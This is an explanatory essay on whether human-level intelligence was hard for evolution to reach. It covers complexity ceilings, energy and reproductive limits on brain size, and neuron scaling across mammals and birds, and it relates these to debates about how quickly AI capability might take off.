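# Was intelligence hard for evolution to reach? Complexity ceilings, lucky accidents and the speed of AI takeoff

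## What it means for intelligence to be hard to reach

Nervous systems began as simple nets of cells in sea animals. The evolution of intelligence is the history of how they came to support learning and planning in many lineages and, in one, science and industry. Biologists study this history for its own sake. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) study it because natural selection is the one process that has certainly produced a human mind, and its record may hold clues to how difficult that was and how quickly things move afterwards.

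The dates make the record puzzling. Neurons first evolved about 600 million years ago, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, and animals with nervous systems have lived in the seas for more than 500 million years. Only one living species has built a technological civilisation. Its ancestors split from those of the chimpanzee about 6 to 7 million years ago, so the differences between humans and chimpanzees arose in roughly the last one per cent of the time since neurons first evolved. Most of the brain's growth came later still. *The Meaning of Brain Size* (Schoenemann, 2010) cites volume estimates for more than 150 fossil skulls spanning 3 million years, during which the brain roughly tripled in size.

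Intelligence here means general intelligence, which is the ability to learn and solve many kinds of problem, including ones the animal's ancestors never met. A spider can build a web with very little of it, while a rat that learns its way around a warehouse has more. Because intelligence comes in degrees, anyone who asks whether it was hard to reach has to say which level they mean, and the answer may vary by level. Carl Shulman, in slides on evolution and AI, treats the cleverness of octopuses, crows and elephants as relatively easy to evolve from a flatworm-like ancestor. He leaves open whether getting from there to human intelligence was also easy or was a hard step, meaning a change whose expected waiting time is much longer than a planet stays habitable.

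### The fluke view and the niche view

The fluke view is that nearly every lineage sits under a complexity ceiling, and that our ancestors got through theirs by a lucky accident. A complexity ceiling is a level of brain size or organisation that a lineage cannot pass without a change in its body plan, genes or way of life. Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* gives a bold version of this view, with two ceilings on natural intelligence. The lower one keeps animals everywhere at a modest level of intelligence because their groups have to stay stable. Human intelligence, with language, took a further event that the essay rates at one in a billion. Nobody can measure the frequency of something seen once, so that number is best read as "very rare".

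People who hold the niche view think that many lineages could become more intelligent, but that most don't because the benefits of greater intelligence outweigh its drawbacks only in certain ways of life (niche dependence, for short). In Live Science's *Intelligence comes at a price*, a neuroscientist compares humans who take the value of intelligence for granted to jellyfish wondering why nobody else has evolved stinging cells, and adds that a gram of brain uses ten times the nutrients of an average gram of the body. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, recorded in August 2024, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen similarly argues that genes can hard-wire the solution to a fixed problem from birth, which works better than a slow, error-prone learning process wherever the niche is static, the animal is short-lived or the brain needs a lot of resources.

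The central disagreement is testable in principle. Suppose a clever lineage, such as crows, spent ten million years in a way of life that rewarded cleverness more than their present one does. They should get much smarter if the niche view is right, and stall if the fluke view is right.

### Improbable, costly, complicated

Both camps can agree that human intelligence was hard to reach and mean quite different things by it.

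A trait is improbable if natural selection is unlikely to find it in the time available, however useful it would be. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) describes an extreme version called Hard Intelligence. In that scenario, workable designs are rare, no smooth path of small improvements leads to them, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces a mind like ours. In the opposite scenario, Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path runs from the first nervous systems to the human brain, and minds like ours evolve on most planets with life.

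A trait can also be hard to reach because its owners leave fewer descendants than relatives without it, even if selection can readily produce it. Brains need extra food, and they also need time to learn. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Shulman considered a small animal with an even chance of dying every few months. If that period is three months, the animal must survive ten periods in a row to finish a thirty-month childhood, and its chance of doing so is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Almost none of the young would live to use what they learned. Some animals have lost brains that their ancestors had. Nautilus' *The Virtue of Being Simple* describes *Sacculina*, a barnacle that sheds its brain during its life, although its free-living ancestors kept theirs into adulthood.

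Finally, a trait can be hard to reach because it is complicated and takes a great deal of new design, with many parts that have to work together. The economist Robin Hanson pictures the brain this way in *General Evolvable Brains*, on Overcoming Bias. In his account, our ancestors finally had enough hard-wired mental tools, or refined enough ones, to copy one another's behaviour reliably, and cultural evolution, which searches much faster than genetic evolution, then took over. Such a history takes a very long time but no great luck. If each part brings a net benefit when it appears, even an extremely complicated organ can be close to inevitable.

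Flight shows that a trait can be complicated and take a lot of energy to maintain without being improbable. It is complicated because a flying animal needs wings, a light body, strong muscles and fast control of all of them. Yet it was not improbable, since insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved it separately. It also seems to take a lot of energy to maintain, judging by how many lineages have lost it. Ostriches, penguins, kiwis and many island birds descend from ancestors that flew, and so do fleas and worker ants. On an island without predators, large flight muscles use food and bring little benefit. Someone who studied only kiwis and ostriches might wrongly conclude that birds could not evolve flight. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, argued that birds, bats and insects showed heavier-than-air flight was possible before engineers achieved it, and that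 intelligent animals should give engineers the same confidence about building minds.

But human intelligence evolved only once, so in that respect the elephant's trunk is a better comparison. Only one living group has a trunk. It has no bones and tens of thousands of small bundles of muscle, and it can pull down a branch or pick up a peanut. The usual assumption is that a trunk is useful to an enormous, short-necked plant-eater and to hardly anything else. That may well be right, but the single case doesn't prove it, because trunks could be just as rare if many animals would benefit from one but evolution very rarely produced it. Likewise, the fact that only humans have human-level intelligence doesn't tell us whether the niche view or the fluke view is right.

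Only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence evolved, so they will always find that it evolved at least once in their own past, however unlikely that was. This bias, called an observation selection effect, arises because observers can only find themselves where observers evolved. It doesn't affect the study of how elephant trunks evolved, because asking that question doesn't require having a trunk.

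### Measuring a brain

Arguments about ceilings rely on comparisons between brains, which researchers make using several different measures. The simplest is mass. A human brain weighs about 1,350 g and an elephant's about 5 kg. But mass doesn't account for the body that the brain has to run. Scientific American notes that a cow's brain is well over 100 times as heavy as a mouse's, yet the cow isn't any smarter. The claim about intelligence is more of an impression than a measurement. Schoenemann warns that fair tests between species are difficult to design. A visual puzzle with candy as the prize, for example, suits humans but tells you little about a dog.

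Eugène Dubois, the anatomist who discovered *Homo erectus*, wanted to correct for the body. As the magazine Sapiens tells it, he gathered brain and body weights for several dozen species and worked out the rate at which one rises with the other. His theory was that bigger animals need more neurons merely for housekeeping, and that this part of the increase adds nothing to intelligence. The correction most people now use is the encephalisation quotient (EQ), which Harry Jerison introduced in 1973. It is the actual mass of the brain divided by the mass one would expect in an average mammal of the same body size. With both masses in grams:

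EQ = brain mass ÷ (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

An average mammal weighing 65 kg would have a brain of about 194 g (0.12 × 65,000^(2/3) ≈ 0.12 × 1,617 ≈ 194). A person of that weight has a brain of 1,350 g, roughly seven times as large.

The human EQ of 7 is sensitive to how it is calculated. Schoenemann gives a range of 5 to 7, depending on which mammals are included in the average. Scientific American gives 7.5, using an exponent of 3/4 instead of 2/3. On that scale, bottlenose dolphins score 5.3, the highest-scoring monkeys 4.8 and oxen 0.5. EQ also changes with body weight, even if brain size stays the same. If the person in the example gains 20 kg, their EQ drops to 5.8.

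Schoenemann's deeper complaint is that people treat EQ as if it were IQ. By one common version of the formula, a cotton-top tamarin, a monkey with a brain of about 10 g, scores 1.8 and a chimpanzee scores 1.7. Yet the tamarin has only about 4 g of brain beyond what is expected for its body size, while the chimpanzee has about 167 g. He argues that rating them as equals is like expecting the radio in a dump truck to need many more circuits than the radio in a small car. Relative brain size does correlate with some behaviour. For example, almost all fruit-eating bats have relatively larger brains than insect-eating bats. But absolute size better predicts how quickly an animal "learns to learn", meaning how soon it realises that the same sort of rule determines where the reward is hidden in every new pair of objects. His complaint matters here because that task is closer to general intelligence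 than a bat's diet is.

A third measure is the number of neurons. Neurons are packed more densely in some groups of animals than in others, so two brains of equal mass can have very different numbers of neurons, a difference that mass and EQ do not capture. A neuron count leaves out where the neurons are, how they connect and how fast signals travel between them. These factors must matter a good deal, since an African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human. Fossil skulls preserve the brain's volume but not its neurons, so arguments about human ancestors still have to rely on brain size.

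### Takeoff and discontinuity

In debates about AI, takeoff is the passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Writers disagree on how quickly this must happen to count as fast. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), as Kokotajlo summarises it for the research group AI Impacts, describes slow takeoffs as lasting decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world economic output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent now. A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's definition would be an upheaval for anyone living through it, and would probably count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

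Kokotajlo applied the test to estimates of past world output, checking whether each doubling followed an earlier one that took no more than four times as long. He found two apparent exceptions, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. The industrial revolution was slow by this test. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued for a fast takeoff, objects to defining takeoff in economic terms. He thinks the most likely future is one where growth stays at about 5 per cent a year until AI kills everyone within seconds, so the years of explosive growth never appear in the statistics.

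A discontinuity is a jump in ability well above the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures the size of a jump in years of past progress. If a score had been rising by two points a year and one new system raised it by twenty, the jump would equal ten years of progress. This measure depends on how one draws the earlier trend, which AI Impacts leaves to judgement.

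Progress can be very rapid without any such jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives the example of world output over 10,000 years. The industrial revolution looks like an explosion on that scale, but it fits a single accelerating curve, so the essay classes it as "continuous, but fast". Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point on it is much higher than the point a millimetre away. The post discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with no break in the curve.

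### When AI arrives and how fast it then moves

How hard it was for evolution to produce human intelligence matters mainly for estimating when engineers can match it. One of two arguments that Shulman and Bostrom distinguish is that if blind selection produced human intelligence without extraordinary luck, the problem cannot be terribly difficult, and engineers should solve it before long. This assumes that what was manageable for evolution is manageable for engineers, and Shulman and Bostrom make clear that this assumption needs separate support.

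The other argument is that engineers could re-run evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10²⁵ neurons are alive in the world. Simulating a billion years of their activity in one year of computing would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, and the fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10¹⁶. A more efficient search would need far fewer operations, but they could not tell whether it would reduce the requirement by 5 orders of magnitude or 25.

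Both arguments fail if human intelligence was improbable, because the Earth would then be one lucky run among a vast number of failures, and a faithful copy of the process would need the same luck. Energy demands have the opposite implication. If mice stay simple because a big brain would use more energy than it is worth to a mouse, that does not stop an engineer who wants intelligence and can buy the electricity.

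The speed of a takeoff depends on the returns to intelligence, meaning how much more a mind can do for each further increase in size, training or quality of design. If intelligence arose through a one-in-a-billion accident, further gains could have come easily afterwards or levelled off, and we can't infer which from the odds of the accident. Complication is the only sense of "hard" that bears on both how difficult intelligence was to evolve and how fast a takeoff would be. If Hanson is right that human ability came from accumulating many separate tools, engineers have many tools to build, and we should expect their progress to come in small steps up to human level and probably beyond it.

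## Limits on brain size from energy and reproduction

Among the reasons human intelligence might have been hard to reach, the physical demands of a large brain are the easiest to measure, and several proposed ceilings come from them. An adult human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass and uses 20 to 25 per cent of its energy at rest. The brains of most mammals use 3 to 4 per cent, and those of monkeys and apes about 8 per cent, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, a paper on how the human brain develops. Estimates of the share in human newborns range from just over 60 per cent to 87 per cent.

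Isler and van Schaik (2014) also point out in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains* that the brain uses energy at a nearly constant rate, whatever the animal is doing, and may suffer permanent damage if it runs short. In a bad year, an animal can live off its fat or skip breeding, but it still has to supply its brain every day. A lineage whose brains grow therefore needs either a sustained increase in energy intake or a lasting reduction in energy use elsewhere in the body.

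### Paying with a smaller gut

In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which says that our ancestors offset the energy used by a larger brain by having a smaller gut. Human resting metabolism looked about normal for a mammal of our size, so if the brain was using much more energy, some other energy-intensive organ had to be using less. The human gut is small for a primate of our weight, and Aiello and Wheeler found that among 18 species of monkeys and apes, those with relatively large brains had relatively small guts. The hypothesis also ties brain size to diet, because an animal can only manage with a small gut if its food is rich and easy to digest.

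Ana Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler tested the idea in 2011 on a much larger sample, 100 species of mammals including 23 primates. They compared organ size with body mass after subtracting fat, because fat adds weight without adding working tissue to supply. They did not find the predicted trade-off in mammals as a whole or in primates. They also found no trade-off between the brain and the heart, lungs, kidneys, spleen or liver. Earlier studies of bats and birds had not found the predicted trade-off either, though flying animals may be a poor test because they keep food in the gut so briefly.

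That rules out the hypothesis as a general rule for mammals. It could still be true of humans, a possibility Isler and van Schaik leave open. They also report an experiment in which guppies bred for large brains ended up with smaller guts, so the trade-off can happen. But the premise that human metabolism is ordinary also looks doubtful. Isler and van Schaik used chimpanzee measurements from 1936 to estimate that a chimpanzee uses 1,080 to 1,250 kcal a day at rest, while a human with about the same fat-free mass uses 1,230 to 1,500. If so, our ancestors met at least part of the brain's energy needs by taking in more energy. Those measurements cover only 27 chimpanzees, most of them infants under three.

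### How long an ape would have to eat

An animal that wants more energy can eat for longer, up to a point. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, tried to work out where that point lies for a primate on raw food. They took 11 species, from the marmoset to the gorilla, estimated how many calories each needs in a day, and divided by the hours it spends feeding. With body mass M in kilograms, the results fit this curve:

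energy eaten per hour (kcal) = 25.352 × M^0.526

They then estimated how much energy the animal uses. The body without its brain uses 70 × M^0.75 kcal a day, a standard formula known as Kleiber's law. Neurons use about 6 kcal a day per billion, according to Herculano-Houzel (2011), *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*. The number of hours an animal must feed each day is its daily energy use divided by the energy it gets from an hour of feeding.

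A 70 kg person with 86 billion neurons needs about 2,210 kcal a day, about 1,694 for the body and 516 for the neurons. A primate of that weight would eat about 237 kcal an hour, so it would have to feed for 9.3 hours every day. By the same calculation, a 125 kg gorilla with 33 billion neurons would have to feed for 8.8 hours.

The limit arises because a primate's energy needs rise faster with body mass (exponent 0.75) than its energy intake per hour of feeding does (0.526). Bigger primates therefore have to eat for longer, and eventually there aren't enough hours in the day. Gorillas average almost 8 hours of feeding a day and reach about 10 in extreme conditions. On 8 hours, a primate could support at most 53 billion neurons, at a body mass of only 24 kg. A heavier primate could support fewer. Giving a gorilla a brain of 2 per cent of its body mass, the human proportion, would add 122 billion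 neurons, which would require another 733 kcal a day, or 2 hours and 12 minutes more feeding.

By the same calculation, *Homo habilis* and the australopithecines would have needed to spend a little over 7 hours a day feeding, much like living apes. *Homo erectus* would have needed more than 8 hours, and Neanderthals and modern humans more than 9. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel conclude that *Homo erectus* and its successors could not have lived on raw food as apes do, and that cooking solved this problem. The primatologist Richard Wrangham had already argued for this. Cooked food is quicker to chew and yields more calories, which leaves more time for activities in which a better brain is useful.

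There is some field evidence that food supply limits ape brain size. Orangutans in Borneo, where food is poorer, have smaller skull capacities than those in Sumatra. The model is weaker than its neat curves make it look. It reproduces the feeding times observed in baboons, chimpanzees and orangutans, a match that Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel call remarkable. But they calculated calories per hour from reported feeding times, so a good match is mostly to be expected. The method also can't distinguish an ape eating as fast as it can from one that could eat faster.

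Isler raised a different objection in National Geographic, that the argument depends mainly on the gorilla because females of the other great apes are smaller than women. Gorillas eat a lot of leaves, which take longer to yield the same calories, and that alone might explain why their brains aren't bigger. The magazine's reporter noted that the study also leaves open whether meat and fat could have supplied enough energy without cooking.

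Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, rebuilt the model with a fixed rate of intake in place of the primate curve. At 500 kcal an hour, early humans could have supported large brains on 5 to 6 hours of foraging, even with a higher allowance for physical activity. They support such a rate with data from the Hadza of Tanzania and the Kalahari Bushmen, who get between 430 and 1,000 kcal per hour of foraging. But these people cook and have bows and good digging tools. Their returns show that humans aren't limited to the ape rate, but not what *Homo erectus* could get from raw food.

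One of their examples shows how strongly the predicted number of neurons depends on the intake curve. They calculate that a 110 kg gorilla that slimmed to 100 kg on the same daily calories could support 60 billion neurons instead of 33 billion. But in the original model, the smaller gorilla would also eat more slowly. It would take in about 129 kcal less over 8.8 hours, while its body would use about 164 kcal less, leaving only enough energy for 6 billion extra neurons. Nobody has measured whether a slimmer gorilla would eat more slowly.

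The archaeological objection to the cooking hypothesis is stronger. Cornélio and colleagues found that maximum brain volume rose roughly linearly over the last 4 million years, with no jump when fire appears. The earliest strong evidence of controlled fire in their survey is about 790,000 years old, from Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel. Weaker traces go back a little over a million years. *Homo ergaster*, an early African relative of *Homo erectus*, had a brain of 800 to 880 cc well before that. Old hearths survive badly, so cooking may have begun earlier than the evidence shows, but there is very little evidence of cooking almost 2 million years ago, when the hypothesis requires it.

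Cornélio and colleagues also fed mice raw or roasted beef for four days and found that the two groups' weights changed similarly. An earlier experiment had found that cooking both meat and tubers benefited mice. The new experiment was short and did not test tubers, so I wouldn't rely much on either result as evidence about human evolution.

We can still make the modest claim that an ape living on leaves and fruit has few spare hours to find and eat the extra food a bigger brain needs. Eating meat would provide more calories per hour, as would pounding and slicing food with stone tools, which are at least 2.5 million years old.

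### The grey ceiling

Even with plenty of food, a large brain takes a long time to grow. *Slowly but Surely* (2025), a study of primates, describes brain growth as the process that limits development, so larger-brained animals mature and start breeding later. Their mothers also have to put more energy into each offspring, which in slow-growing mammals such as apes means longer gaps between births. In an experiment on guppies, females bred for larger brains had fewer young.

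Larger-brained animals do live longer, which gives them more years in which to breed. Whether the extra years make up for the slow start depends on the maximum rate of population growth, r. This is the yearly rate at which a population would grow if conditions were ideal and no female died before her last birth. The ecologist Lamont Cole published an equation for it in 1954:

1 = e^(−r) + b·e^(−rα) − b·e^(−r(ω+1))

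Here α is a female's age at her first birth, ω is her age at her last, and b is the number of daughters she has per year between those ages. The equation adds up her daughters, giving less weight to later ones, because in a growing population an early daughter has more time to produce descendants.

Wild chimpanzees first give birth at about 13, then about every 5.5 years until about 42. Half the young are female, so b is 0.5 ÷ 5.5, or 0.091. Solving the equation by trial and error gives r = 0.0385: 0.962 + 0.091 × (0.606 − 0.191) ≈ 1. A chimpanzee population can therefore grow by at most 3.9 per cent a year, doubling in 18 years. The table repeats the calculation for other apes and human foragers, using similarly rounded values and a last birth at 42 throughout. The final column gives the share of daughters that must survive to breed to keep the population from shrinking, assuming no adult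 dies early.

| | First birth (age) | Years between births | Maximum growth per year | Daughters that must survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | 10 | 4.5 | 5.5% | 27% |
| Chimpanzee | 13 | 5.5 | 3.9% | 37% |
| Orangutan | 15 | 8 | 2.0% | 57% |
| Human forager | 19 | 3.5 | 4.2% | 29% |

Orangutans already breed almost too slowly to sustain their population. A female has 1.75 daughters in a full breeding life, and the species survives because so few orangutans die young. Suppose a larger brain delayed her first birth to age 18 and lengthened the gap between births to ten years. She would then have 1.25 daughters, four in five of them would have to survive for the population to sustain itself, and the maximum growth rate would fall below 1 per cent. That rate reaches zero when a full breeding life produces exactly one daughter.

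Isler and van Schaik call the brain size at which this becomes unsustainable the grey ceiling. A species can die out before its growth rate reaches zero, because it recovers too slowly from one drought or epidemic to survive the next. It also adapts slowly when its surroundings change. Natural selection favours a larger brain whenever its owners leave more descendants than their neighbours do, for instance because they survive better, even if the whole population then recovers more slowly. A lineage can therefore evolve past the ceiling, which limits brain size because species that exceed it go extinct.

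The main evidence for it comes from *Why are there so few smart mammals (but so many smart birds)?* (Isler and Van Schaik, 2008), which compared brain mass with maximum population growth rates across mammals and birds. Growth rates fell as brain mass rose, because the longer lives of large-brained species did not fully make up for their slower reproduction. Body size did not account for the result, although large animals do breed slowly. Growth rates did not fall steeply in mammals that breed cooperatively or in most birds whose chicks hatch helpless. In both groups, the mother has help feeding the young.

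The trend is loose, so we shouldn't expect a sharp cutoff at a particular brain volume. Gorillas, for example, have larger brains than chimpanzees, but their populations can grow faster, based on the figures in the table. In later modelling, Isler and van Schaik put the ceiling for an ape that raises its young alone at about 600 to 700 cc, an estimate they call tentative and conservative. The fossil volumes that Cornélio and colleagues collected range from 375 to 550 cc for *Australopithecus afarensis* and from 510 to 650 cc for *Homo habilis*. The 1.8-million-year-old skulls from Dmanisi in Georgia reach 680 to 770 cc. If the estimate is roughly right, our ancestors passed the ceiling around 2 million years ago.

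### Help with the young

Human foragers are an exception to the ape pattern. They start breeding later than any other ape and have brains about three times as large, yet in the table their maximum growth rate is slightly above the chimpanzee's because their births are closer together. A chimpanzee mother feeds her young largely by herself and can't support another until the last is nearly independent. A human mother can wean a child years before it can find its own food, because fathers, grandmothers, older children and others help feed it, so she doesn't have to supply all the energy for its large brain.

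If that is how our ancestors got past the ceiling, then care by others should go with larger brains in other animals too. It does in placental mammals as a whole, and within carnivores and within rodents. But among non-human primates, species whose mothers get help, such as marmosets, breed faster instead and have smaller brains than species whose mothers manage alone. Isler and van Schaik argue that this is because helpers in these species mostly carry the infants, and much of a primate's brain growth takes place in the womb, where helpers can't directly support it. That is plausible, but without this added explanation the prediction fails in primates, the group that includes humans.

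Their statistical model of primate brain size points to a similar weakness. Lifespan, the quality and stability of the diet, and the size of newborns together accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in relative brain size among non-human primates. Adding care by others and group size raised that only to 82.5 per cent. With humans included the figure was 86 per cent, but that adds only one species, which is unusual in most respects.

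The larger difficulty is that comparisons between living species show which traits go together but not which came first, as Isler and van Schaik acknowledge. Shared care may have allowed large brains to evolve, or people may have needed large brains before they could share care. Krist Vaesen discusses an argument of the second kind by Benoît Dubreuil, in which human cooperation in feeding and breeding depends on the ability to restrain impulses and keep a goal in mind, and goes back only to *Homo heidelbergensis*, 700,000 to 300,000 years ago. Brains had long been well over 700 cc by then, so care of that kind would have come too late to lift the ceiling.

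Sarah Blaffer Hrdy takes the opposite view in Natural History's *Meet the Alloparents*, arguing that cooperative breeding began among upright apes, before big brains evolved. Marmosets partly support her, because they show that an animal doesn't need a large brain to help with another's young. But they don't show that a small-brained ape could breed cooperatively the way humans do. *Looking for unity in diversity* (Burkart, van Schaik and Griesser, 2017) describes the human version as including helpers past breeding age, extensive food sharing among adults and a division of labour between the sexes.

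Fossils and tools can't yet settle the order. Cut marks on the bones of large animals go back 2.5 million years, and Isler and van Schaik suspect that hunting or scavenging in groups came first, because a large carcass is more than the hunters can eat at once and the surplus could feed mothers and children. The earliest good evidence of care is healed injuries and chronic illnesses in *Homo erectus* about 1.8 million years ago, which suggest that others kept the sufferers alive. But this evidence can't show that help with children came earlier, because it concerns care for the sick and dates from about the time the brain was passing the supposed ceiling. The same evidence also fits a gradual history with no single trigger, in which a little more help allowed a slightly larger brain and the larger brain made for better help.

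### Ceilings that depend on how an animal lives

These limits on brain size can change. The feeding-time limit rises if an animal can get more calories per hour. The grey ceiling rises if more adults help feed each child, and the estimate of 600 to 700 cc applies only to an ape whose mothers raise their young without help. Human brains are well above both limits as they apply to other apes, even though human neurons use as much energy as those of other primates.

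For an ape that keeps an ape's way of life, though, the limits may be quite firm. A slightly cleverer orangutan would still have no help with her young, and while mothers raise their offspring alone, each increase in brain size brings the species closer to extinction. This favours the niche view over any version of the fluke view in which the obstacle lies in the brain itself. It is weaker evidence against a version in which the lucky accident was a change in the way of life. Shared care can't have been that accident by itself, since it evolved separately in marmosets, wolves, meerkats and many birds. None of these animals has a brain close to the size of ours, so shared care evidently allows a larger brain but does little to cause one.

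## Neuron counts and whether primates escaped a limit

The limits on energy and reproduction apply to any large brain, whatever its internal design. Another version of the fluke view puts the obstacle inside the brain, in the number of neurons that fit into each gram. At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

1. In most mammals, neurons get larger as brains do, so extra brain mass adds few extra neurons.
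2. General intelligence depends on the number of neurons in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which in mammals includes the cerebral cortex.
3. Primates changed the rule, and their neurons stay small as their brains grow.
4. Human intelligence therefore rested on a rare accident of brain architecture, and animals without it are stuck.

The premises draw on work by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who co-authored the feeding-time model. The conclusion goes beyond these premises, because a change can be very important without being rare or accidental.

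### Counting neurons in a liquid

The older way to count neurons, called stereology, is to slice a brain thinly, count the cells in small windows under a microscope and scale the count up to the whole volume. In 2005 Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced a faster method, the isotropic fractionator, which first turns the brain into a uniform liquid.

The researcher preserves the brain, cuts it into parts and grinds each part with detergent in a glass tube. This breaks the cells open but leaves their nuclei whole. Each cell has one nucleus, so the number of nuclei equals the number of cells. A fluorescent dye that binds to DNA makes the nuclei visible. The researcher shakes the liquid and counts the nuclei in several tiny samples. If a thousandth of a millilitre contains 1,000 nuclei, 100 millilitres contain 100 million. An antibody then marks a protein found in the nuclei of neurons.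 If it marks half of the 500 or more nuclei checked, the tissue had 50 million neurons.

Uneven packing doesn't matter once the tissue is liquid. But the method destroys all information about how the neurons were connected, and any neuron the antibody misses is counted among the other cells.

### A human cortex on the rodent plan

A neuronal scaling rule relates the mass of a brain, or part of one, to its number of neurons:

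mass = constant × neurons^k

Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, give the exponent k for the cortex as 1.576 across non-primate mammals and 1.087 across primates. A non-primate cortex with twice as many neurons is therefore 3 times as heavy, and a primate cortex 2.1 times as heavy. With ten times as many neurons, a non-primate cortex is 38 times as heavy and a primate cortex 12 times.

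Rodents follow much the same rule as elephants and hoofed mammals, according to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, even though they are more closely related to primates. So the pooled non-primate rule can stand in for a rodent-type brain. For a cortex of 2,052 g, the two rules predict 3.4 billion neurons in a non-primate and 35.9 billion in a primate. The human cortex has about 16.3 billion. Scaling to that number gives:

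rodent-type cortex: 2,052 g × (16.3 ÷ 3.4)^1.576 ≈ 24,000 g

primate cortex: 2,052 g × (16.3 ÷ 35.9)^1.087 ≈ 870 g

A rodent-type cortex with our number of neurons would weigh about 24 kg, or 19 kg using the equation's published, rounded constants. The rest of the brain would bring the total to roughly 30 kg. Sperm whale brains, the heaviest of any animal, weigh 8 to 10 kg. The rule relating cortical neurons to body mass implies a body of about 165 tonnes, the size of a very large blue whale. These figures extrapolate far beyond any animal measured so far, but they show why a rodent lineage could not reach our number of neurons just by growing larger.

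The result depends on matching the number of neurons in the cortex. A non-primate brain with the human total of 86 billion neurons would weigh only about 7.5 kg, which is within the range of living whales' brains. Most of its neurons would be in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement.

Density measurements fit the idea that neurons are larger in larger brains. A milligram of cortical grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the cortex's neurons, has up to 122,000 neurons in a mouse, about 21,000 in a human and about 3,700 in an African elephant. As brains grew, neuron density fell much less in primates than in other mammals, though primates didn't start with a higher density. Some other mammals also depart from the usual relationship between brain size and neuron count. Raccoons have about twice as many neurons as expected for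 their brain size, and the one brown bear studied had about a quarter of the expected number in its cortex.

Humans have no more cortical neurons than the primate rule predicts. A primate with a 1,460 g brain should have about 24.5 billion, and humans have an estimated 16.3 billion. The human figure is uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion from three studies, and individuals in each study differed at least twofold. But none of these averages is evidence that humans evolved a new way of packing neurons. This is what researchers mean when they call the human brain a scaled-up primate brain.

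### Longer wires

Even if its neurons are small, a bigger brain needs longer axons, the fibres along which neurons send signals. At 5 metres per second, a signal takes 30 milliseconds to travel 15 cm and 60 milliseconds to travel 30 cm. Thicker axons can offset this delay, because in axons with an insulating sheath, speed rises roughly in proportion to thickness.

But thick axons take up space. Suppose a brain doubles both its volume and its number of neurons. Distances across it grow by a factor of 1.26, the cube root of 2. To keep delays the same, each long axon has to be 1.26 times as thick as well as 1.26 times as long, so it takes up twice the space (1.26 × 1.26 × 1.26 = 2). There are also twice as many axons, so the wiring needs four times the space in a brain only twice as big. The brain has to grow again to fit it, which makes the axons longer still.

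Real brains reduce the problem by keeping most connections short and reserving thick, fast axons for a few long routes. As a result, distant regions exchange less information, and each extra neuron contributes less to the work of the whole brain. But elephants have brains three times as heavy as ours, so if delays make brains unworkable beyond some size, that size is probably well above the human one.

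### Parrots, songbirds and four large shifts

Some birds also combine small neurons with a large pallium, which weakens the case that primates did so by accident. In 2016 Olkowicz and colleagues counted neurons in parrots and songbirds, including crows. According to *Bird brains*, they found that these birds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size, and a larger share of them in the forebrain. Small, closely packed neurons also have shorter connections, which may speed up processing.

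*Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* uses the same data to compare neuron counts in the pallium and the cerebellum. Parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for every one in the cerebellum, compared with 0.98 for songbirds, 0.7 for other birds and 0.26 for mammals.

Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, looked for the points in evolution at which the scaling rules for neuron numbers changed. They counted neurons in 107 species of reptiles and 37 of birds, then added published counts to reach a total of 251 species of reptiles, birds and mammals. A 90 kg Nile crocodile has 83 million neurons, while a goldcrest, a 4.5 g bird, has 164 million. On average, birds and mammals have about 20 times as many neurons as reptiles of the same body mass.

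They then placed the species on a family tree and used a statistical model to search for branches where the relation between mass and neuron number had changed. The model didn't need to be told where to look. They kept only shifts with a probability above 70 per cent, in groups with more than three sampled species. In over 300 million years of evolution, they found four major ones:

- at the origin of mammals
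- at the origin of birds
- in the core land birds, which include hawks, owls, falcons, parrots and songbirds
- in the anthropoid primates, meaning monkeys and apes

Core land birds and anthropoid primates ended up with the same relation between brain mass and number of neurons. Other birds and mammals share a relation with fewer neurons for a given brain mass, and reptiles have the fewest.

Kverková and colleagues take the small number of shifts as a sign of strong constraints. That seems fair, but four shifts is a minimum, because their threshold excludes changes in a single species, such as the raccoon, and hardly anyone has counted neurons in fish or amphibians. Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, note that various cold-blooded fish also have densely packed neurons. Parrots and songbirds can't count as two separate escapes,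 however, because the model places a single shift in the group that includes both.

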